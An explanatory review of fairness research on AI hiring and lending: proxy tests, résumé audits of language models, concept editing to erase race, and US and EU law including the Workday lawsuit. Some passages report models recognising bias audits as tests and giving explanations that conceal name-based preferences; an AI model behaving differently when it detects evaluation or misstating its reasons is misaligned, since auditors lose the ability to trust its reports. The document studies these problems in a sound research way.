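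The result depends heavily on $B$, which the company running the test chooses. In the earlier example of a refitted formula, 70% of a neighbourhood's residents belonged to a group that made up 40% of all applicants. Living there is evidence of strength 3.5 that an applicant belongs to the group, so the test would flag the neighbourhood with $B$ at 3 but not at 19. Yet refitting the formula put a penalty of 1.8 points on living there. A feature can therefore pass the test when $B$ is high and still absorb much of the discrimination.

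Lenders often don't know applicants' race and have to estimate it, which makes proxies look weaker than they are. Sharma calculates that if 95% of a neighbourhood's residents belong to a group, the estimates might show only 86%, so the test needs a lower threshold. The test also fails if the estimates of race rely on the feature being tested, as when a lender uses addresses to estimate race and then tests postcodes.

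Companies usually delete a feature they consider a proxy, but Sharma suggests adjusting it instead. A second model uses the other features to calculate a correction for each person. It learns to keep the corrections as small as possible while making the adjusted feature reveal less about the sensitive attribute.

In Californian census data, the test with $B$ set to 3 flagged education as a proxy for one small racial category, because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to belong to it. Deleting education made income predictions slightly less accurate. At the three strongest settings, one version of the adjuster kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost.

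Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace, funded the research, and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Lenders have an interest in keeping predictive features and choosing their own thresholds, so an auditor should ask how strong the evidence behind each feature is, not just whether the feature passed.

The test shows what a feature could reveal, but it doesn't show whether a model uses that feature. It also examines one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal an applicant's race only in combination. Sharma suggests applying the same idea to a language model's whole input, using a classifier to flag revealing text and a tool to rewrite it. Sharma hasn't tested this.

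The test could help researchers choose proxies of different strengths for an experiment on displacement. If a model uses proxies to infer race, redacting race should increase the influence of a college that strongly indicates race more than that of a postcode that weakly indicates it.

### Separating qualifications from names and addresses

Another approach uses realistic applicants to trace how race or sex affects their scores. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics. Education, experience, names and home states therefore vary with sex and race roughly as they do among real workers. Models scored each résumé for suitability from 0 to 100.

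Yu and colleagues divide the difference between groups into three parts. One part comes from education and years of experience, which they treat as legitimate. Another comes from names and home states, which they treat as proxies. The rest is the direct effect of race or sex. The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores for accountants.

| Source of the difference | Men's advantage over women |
|---|---|
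| Education and experience | +1.6 points |
| Name and state | −2.6 points |
| Direct effect of sex | +2.2 points |
| Total | +1.2 points |

Which features are legitimate is a matter of judgment. For instance, a home state could be relevant to a job that requires a state licence. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) leaves the choice to the analyst, but notes that if sex affects education, which in turn affects experience, an analyst who accepts experience as legitimate should accept education too. Otherwise, separating the permitted effects from the rest requires stronger assumptions.

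Yu and colleagues analysed 80 cases in which the résumé didn't state the applicant's sex or race or include a photo. Each case combined a model, an occupation, and either sex or race. They found a significant direct effect in 49 cases and conclude that removing demographic information isn't enough, because models infer it from names and other details and use it directly.

### Why these direct effects are doubtful

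Yu and colleagues built the résumés in a way that should rule out a direct effect in these 80 cases. Software wrote each résumé from the applicant's name, state, education, experience and age, plus random details such as fictional employers. Sex and race could influence the text only through those features, and the analysis controls for age. If a model infers from the name Jennifer that an applicant is a woman and lowers her score, that counts as a proxy effect because it comes through the name.

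Some direct effects could have appeared anyway because the analysis grouped details that the models received in full. To make the estimates more stable, Yu and colleagues sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, combined the states into four regions, and reduced seven levels of education to three.

For example, associate's and bachelor's degrees are in the same group. Suppose a model gives 60 points to an applicant with an associate's degree and 70 to one with a bachelor's. If 50% of the women in this group and 70% of the men have a bachelor's degree, the women average 65 points and the men 67. Those 2 points would appear in the analysis as a direct effect of sex, although the model's scores depended only on the degree.

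*Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) describes a similar problem in statistics. When an intermediate variable has two categories and classification errors are equally common in both groups, those errors inflate the estimated direct effect and shrink the estimated indirect effect.

Grouping doesn't easily explain the signs of the effects, though. If part of a name's effect leaked into the direct effect, the two should usually have the same sign. In Yu and colleagues' full results, the direct effect and the effect of names and states have opposite signs in 33 of the 49 cases. Leakage from education could explain some of these, but another likely cause is that names and sex are almost inseparable in the data.

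Estimating the direct effect of sex requires predicting how men with female-typical names would score, and there are few such men. Suppose men score 1 point higher than women overall, but the few men with female-typical names happen to score 4 points higher than women with such names. The estimated direct effect would be about +4 and the estimated name effect about −3. Such errors push the two estimates in opposite directions. Surnames are a weaker guide to race than first names are to sex, and opposite signs were indeed less common for race (14 of 23 cases) than for sex (19 of 26).

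The gaps that cancel out are doubtful for the same reason. Across all 120 cases, with and without photos, six had a direct and an indirect effect that offset each other and left no significant total effect. For software developers, GPT-4o mini had a direct effect of 0.9 points favouring women and an indirect effect of 0.8 points favouring men. An audit of average scores would miss both. But all six cases come from résumés without photos, where a direct effect shouldn't exist. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, a genetics methods paper, warns that estimates of effects that cancel this way are prone to false positives.

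Cancellation between legitimate features and proxies is more plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B scored software developers, education and experience favoured men by 2.8 points, while names and states favoured women by 1.5. The direct effect was close to zero, as it should be.

Gender can have a sizeable direct effect when a résumé includes a photo. For construction labourers, the direct effect in the model InternVL2 favoured men by 0.1 points without photos and by 7.4 points with them.

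The photos also allow a rough check for displacement, because they make sex and race visible. If hiding these attributes makes a model rely more on proxies, names and states should have a larger effect without photos. In Yu and colleagues' results, they did in 13 of 20 comparisons for sex but only 5 of 20 for race. The estimates are too unreliable to show whether displacement occurs, and a photo reveals more than sex and race.

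A researcher can find out how a man would score with a woman's name by changing the name on his résumé and having the model score it again. Swapping the names, colleges and states of PopResume's realistic applicants in this way would avoid the need to guess. Yu and colleagues also suggest building models with a known bias to see whether their method recovers it.

### Ways a test can mislead

The most familiar problem is proxies that carry job-relevant information, such as the clubs and hobbies that Tan and colleagues added to résumés. A displacement test is less vulnerable to this problem, but a researcher should still use several pairs of colleges, because the colleges in any one pair differ in more than race.

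Comparing selection rates in percentage points can mislead when suppression changes how many applicants a model selects. Suppose a model selects 60% of applicants from one college and 42% from another for interview. An instruction then makes it much more lenient, raising the rates to 98% and 96%. The gap has shrunk from 18 points to 2, mainly because both rates are now close to 100%, but the odds of an interview are still about twice as high for the first college. This could easily happen, since Christian and Mazor found that instructions to ignore race and gender made models even more likely to answer yes. Asking the model to choose a fixed number of applicants would avoid the problem.

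Unrealistic prompts can make a proxy more noticeable than it is in real applications, as they did in the mortgage audit. A model may also identify such prompts as a test.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* asked five recent models to rank four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. The models tied them every time. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether race affects their rankings. When asked what such requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias.

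The same study then hid the compared applications among others of varying quality, and the models described only 2% of those requests as tests of bias. When a request contained a single application, they never described it that way. A displacement test should therefore either show the model one application at a time, in separate conversations, or mix the versions with other applications.

The wording of the question about the test's purpose also matters. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, they picked the fairness test for 70% of the hidden comparisons, but also for 74% of similar sets in which race didn't vary.

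Mistakes in assigning names to applications can look like discrimination. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reworded instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but a scheduling error had given Black names to weaker applications. When the analysis compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points. The order of applicants can also matter. Those listed first ranked 0.11 places higher in the hidden comparisons. Researchers should randomise the order and check that every group gets equally strong applications in every condition.

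Finally, a test should record both decisions and stated reasons. Mistral's bias in the mortgage audit showed mainly in its reasons, while the influence of prestige in Jinadu and colleagues' test showed mainly in the models' choices. But asking for reasons can change a decision, so testers should ask for only the decision in some runs.

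## Erasing the attribute or using it to correct decisions

An employer that finds a gap between groups can try to make the model unable to use race or sex, or it can use data on race and sex to find and correct the unfair part of its decisions. Researchers have tried the first approach inside language models. The case for the second comes mostly from simpler statistical models, and US law restricts that approach more.

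### Why anti-bias instructions failed in realistic tasks

Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They used about 110 real résumés and changed only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The realistic prompts added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

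The table shows how many percentage points more often each model recommended Black candidates than White ones, averaged over the four instructions. The Claude figures come from Sonnet 4 in the first two columns and 3.5 Sonnet in the last two.

| Model | Simple prompt | With details about Meta | Details and written reasoning | Details, reasoning and selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
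| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

Among four open models, Mistral Small 24B had the largest average gap, at 11.6 points. The gaps between men and women were generally smaller and favoured women.

Some models accepted nearly everyone under the simple prompt, so there was little room for a gap. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o accepted only about 75% of candidates under the simple prompt and 59% with the details about Meta. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages on diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those passages. Similar gaps appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

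These models date from 2024 and 2025. Gao and colleagues tested newer ones and found no racial gap above about 3 points, but their prompt had no text about company culture and no instruction to be selective. So current models might still fail the more realistic test.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and found no mention of race or gender in any explanation. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience was transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

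Removing the names didn't remove the preference either. In an anonymous résumé, a single line about a college's alumni network produced the preference for Howard and Morehouse over Georgetown and Emory. It averaged 2.3 to 7.6 points in the four open models.

### Affine concept editing with numbers

Karvonen and Marks then tried the internal edit outlined at the start, which they call affine concept editing. In a made-up model that illustrates the method, each activation has only two numbers. The first tracks race and the second tracks experience.

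1. Texts associated with White people have average activations of (6, 5), and matching texts associated with Black people have (2, 5).
2. The difference is (4, 0). Shrunk to length one, it gives the race direction, (1, 0).
3. The midpoint between the groups along that direction is 4.
4. A résumé produces the activation (2.5, 7). The edit changes it to (4, 7).

Every résumé ends up with 4 as its first number and keeps its own second number. An older method sets the position along the race direction to zero, which in this example is outside the normal range of both groups. That method damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

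In a real model, the difference between groups is spread over thousands of numbers. Scaling it by how much each number varies helped preserve the Gemma-3 models' general abilities, but it also tilts the direction away from the true difference between the groups. Suppose the difference is (3, 4) and the second number varies four times as much as the first. The scaled direction is then proportional to (3, 1), and neutralising it leaves a difference of (−0.9, 2.7) between the groups' averages, which is 57% of the original distance. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee equal averages, so the edit has to be justified by how well it works in tests.

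### Smaller gaps at some cost

The next table shows the gaps before and after the edit, in percentage points. Positive numbers are gaps in favour of Black candidates or the historically Black colleges. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Gap by name | Gap by college | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.1 → −0.5 | +2.3 → +0.3 | −0.5 |
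| Gemma-3 12B | +10.3 → +0.2 | +7.6 → −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +3.8 → +0.5 | +2.6 → +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6 → −0.6 | +7.6 → −1.0 | −0.1 |

In prompts with details about General Motors and a demand for selectivity, the edit reduced average racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.8 points to less than 1. These results are impressive because the race direction came from a synthetic dataset with no real résumés.

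Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1% and always under 2.5%. Those figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. With a single instruction, the gap reached 4.5 points between colleges and 5.4 points between men and women. An employer would normally use one instruction, so it should test the edit with that one.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. In Mistral, the average acceptance rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for White candidates barely changed, so the edit only removed a bonus for Black candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, the rates rose from 58.6% for Black candidates and 48.3% for White candidates to about 67% for both. Removing a preference between groups wouldn't make a model more lenient towards both, so the edit must have changed something else.

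An employer can use this method only if it can change the model's activations. Employers that use Claude, Gemini or GPT through the developer's ordinary service can't do this, so they would have to rely on the developer to apply the method.

### Whether erasure could cause displacement

In the earlier formula, refitting to past decisions moved weight to the neighbourhood. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so it involves no refitting, but the edited model could still come to rely more on a proxy in other ways.

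The edit may leave traces of race behind. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) explains that a linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers, can't recover a concept if every group has the same average activation, but a nonlinear classifier may still do so. For example, after an edit, one number might always be 0 for White applicants and equally often 1 or −1 for Black applicants. Both groups average 0, but squaring the number identifies every applicant's race. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could use such a trace. This would be displacement only if they relied on the trace more after the edit than before.

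The edit may also remove useful information. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), earlier work suggests that linear methods often do this. If the race direction overlaps with the model's representation of a technical qualification, the edit makes that qualification count for less, and the model may then rely more on a college's prestige.

Race could also affect a decision through another concept, such as expertise. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found that pushing a model's activations along a direction associated with expertise changed its hiring decisions. If a name has already made the model rate an applicant as less expert, neutralising race in a later layer won't undo that. Editing every layer, as Karvonen and Marks do, should reduce this risk because it starts before the model has formed most of its assessment of the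 applicant.

Their college results show little sign of displacement, since the gap shrank in all four models. In Gemma-3 12B it also changed direction, from 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges to 2.1 points in favour of Georgetown and Emory. The model may always have rated Georgetown and Emory as more prestigious, with a preference for Black candidates hiding this, much as French employers' goodwill may have hidden a disadvantage in minority candidates' CVs. The edit could instead have made prestige matter more, or the 2.1 points could be partly chance, since each college group had only about 220 applications per instruction. The crossed test described earlier could distinguish these explanations, but the résumés here never stated the applicant's race.

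Some evidence of side effects comes from outside hiring. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four bias-reduction methods, including one that alters activations, to ten language models and measured stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race. Reducing one kind of bias often changed the others. These changes were between categories of stereotype rather than from race to a proxy for race, so they are a stronger reason to test for displacement onto proxies than to expect it.

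Newer methods try to remove nonlinear traces too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove them gradually and measure how much useful information is lost along the way. They find the loss is smaller in more capable models, which keep different concepts more separate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that its method can hide an attribute completely, but only under stated assumptions, including that the method preserves everything else perfectly. Even with perfect erasure, a model still couldn't make allowances for someone's background.

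### Using the attribute in training but not in decisions

Fairness methods can use a sensitive attribute to build a model but hide it when the model judges a person. Affine concept editing does this: it needs texts labelled by race to find the race direction, but then applies the same edit to every résumé.

Yang and Dobbie's two proposed models for bail decisions are simpler examples. One uses the same value of race for everyone when it makes predictions, as Pope and Sydnor proposed. The other learns a formula only from data on White defendants and applies it to everyone.

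A more ambitious approach trains a model to select people from each group at equal rates without using group membership as an input. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova criticised this approach in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), partly with an example about hiring and hair length. The following version uses invented numbers.

An employer has 100 jobs and 200 applicants, 100 men and 100 women. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women are experienced. Eighty of the women and 20 of the men have long hair, and hair length has nothing to do with experience. If the employer hires by experience alone, 60 men and 40 women get jobs, but it wants to hire 50 of each.

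If it uses sex openly, it can replace ten experienced men with ten inexperienced women. If the model can't see sex, it can reach the same total by favouring long hair:

| | Using sex openly | Using hair length |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced applicants who lose a job | 10 men | 12 men and 2 women |
| Inexperienced applicants who gain one | 10 women | 12 women and 2 men |
| Final result | 50 men, 50 women | 50 men, 50 women |

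The second method replaces 14 experienced people instead of 10. It also takes jobs from two experienced women with short hair and gives them to two inexperienced men with long hair. Hair length had no effect when the employer hired by experience, so its entire effect here is displacement caused by a measure meant to help women.

A developer could create the same problem in a language model by rewarding it for equal callback rates across groups on résumés without names. The model could equalise the rates by favouring colleges, hobbies or phrases common in one group. Rewarding it for giving the same answer when only the name changes wouldn't create this incentive, because it doesn't require equal rates across different résumés.

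### Using the attribute in decisions

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that even someone who wants to help a disadvantaged group should let the model see race. In their view, the model should predict as accurately as possible, and the decision-maker can then choose a different cut-off for each group. In data on US college students, they found that a model with access to race selected students with better grades for any given share of Black students.

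Race can improve a prediction because the same information may mean different things in different groups. Suppose test scores predict job performance for White applicants, while school grades predict it for Black applicants. A model without access to race gives each measure half the weight for every applicant.

| Black applicant | Test score | Grades | Blind prediction | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
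| First | 80 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Second | 40 | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The blind model ranks these two in the wrong order. Lowering the cut-off for all Black applicants wouldn't fix that, but including race as an input would. The similarity measure that Dwork and colleagues proposed could also reflect such differences.

These arguments assume that the employer's performance records are reliable. If supervisors underrate Black employees, a model that sees race will learn to underrate Black applicants too, and may reproduce the supervisors' bias more closely than a model that doesn't see race.

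Kleinberg and colleagues also had a model trained on the outcome it was predicting. An employer that uses a general-purpose language model to rate résumés has no such model, and telling the language model each applicant's race could trigger the preferences that Karvonen and Marks found. A safer arrangement is to hide race from the language model, keep it in a separate file, and later compare the model's scores with job performance in each group. If Black employees who scored 60 do as well as White employees who scored 65, the scores are too low for Black employees relative to White employees.

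The right correction would depend on the model and the task. Many recent models slightly favour women for interviews, but Keita and colleagues found that all five models they tested estimated higher salaries for men. Adding points for men to balance the interviews could therefore make pay less equal. Similarly, a correction fitted to GPT-4o mini, which slightly favoured Black-sounding names, would bias GPT-5.4 mini, in which Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap.

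### Limits on correction in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject applicants because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban on disparate treatment protects every group, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. A White man rejected because a model favours Black or female candidates could therefore sue on the same terms as anyone else.

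In 1991 Congress added a more specific rule that bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. That rules out the separate cut-offs that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, at least for hiring tests. The statute doesn't mention language models, but a numerical score that decides who gets an interview looks a lot like a test result.

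Employers have more freedom while they design a test than after they see the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the court said an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to all races. By that reasoning, an employer that compares several models and picks an equally accurate one with a smaller racial gap has a stronger legal position than one that changes individual scores. It is less clear whether training methods that use race and then hide it are lawful.

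Title VII also covers disparate impact. If a practice burdens one group more than others, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer may lose if it refuses a less harmful alternative.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws.

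### The case against Workday

In the main private case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, job applicant Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In a 2024 order, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue.

In June 2026, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could pursue a claim that Workday's software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". If the plaintiffs prove their claim, that defence won't be enough, because a gap in employment can be both a qualification and a sign of illness.

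The June ruling also extended the reach of California's employment law, which can apply because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to use California's law even though federal agencies have withdrawn.

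The court hasn't decided whether the software discriminated, or whether applicants can sue as a class over race, sex and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November 2026, in which Workday opposes those classes and asks the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

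Workday argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday had handed over didn't include it. Never recording an attribute may make it easier for a company to say its model is blind to it, but it also makes it harder to check whether the model treats groups equally.

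### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their providers to look for bias in the data used to build them. But EU data protection law normally restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, which makes these checks difficult.

Article 10(5) of the Act therefore creates an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process these sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They may not share the sensitive data with other organisations, and they must restrict access, record why they needed the data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age aren't in this specially protected category, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to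 them.

As adopted in 2024, the exception covers the companies that build high-risk systems but not the employers that use them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to employers and other users, and to systems that aren't high-risk. It also proposed loosening the standard for high-risk systems from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The amendment's final wording will determine whether employers can rely on the exception for their own audits.

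The exception concerns data protection, so it doesn't permit an employer to choose applicants by ethnicity. EU equality law separately bans direct discrimination, though it lets member states allow some measures that compensate for disadvantage. A company could use ethnicity data to discover that its model undervalues degrees from certain countries, then correct the weight on those degrees for everyone. Adding points for an applicant's ethnicity would need a separate legal basis.
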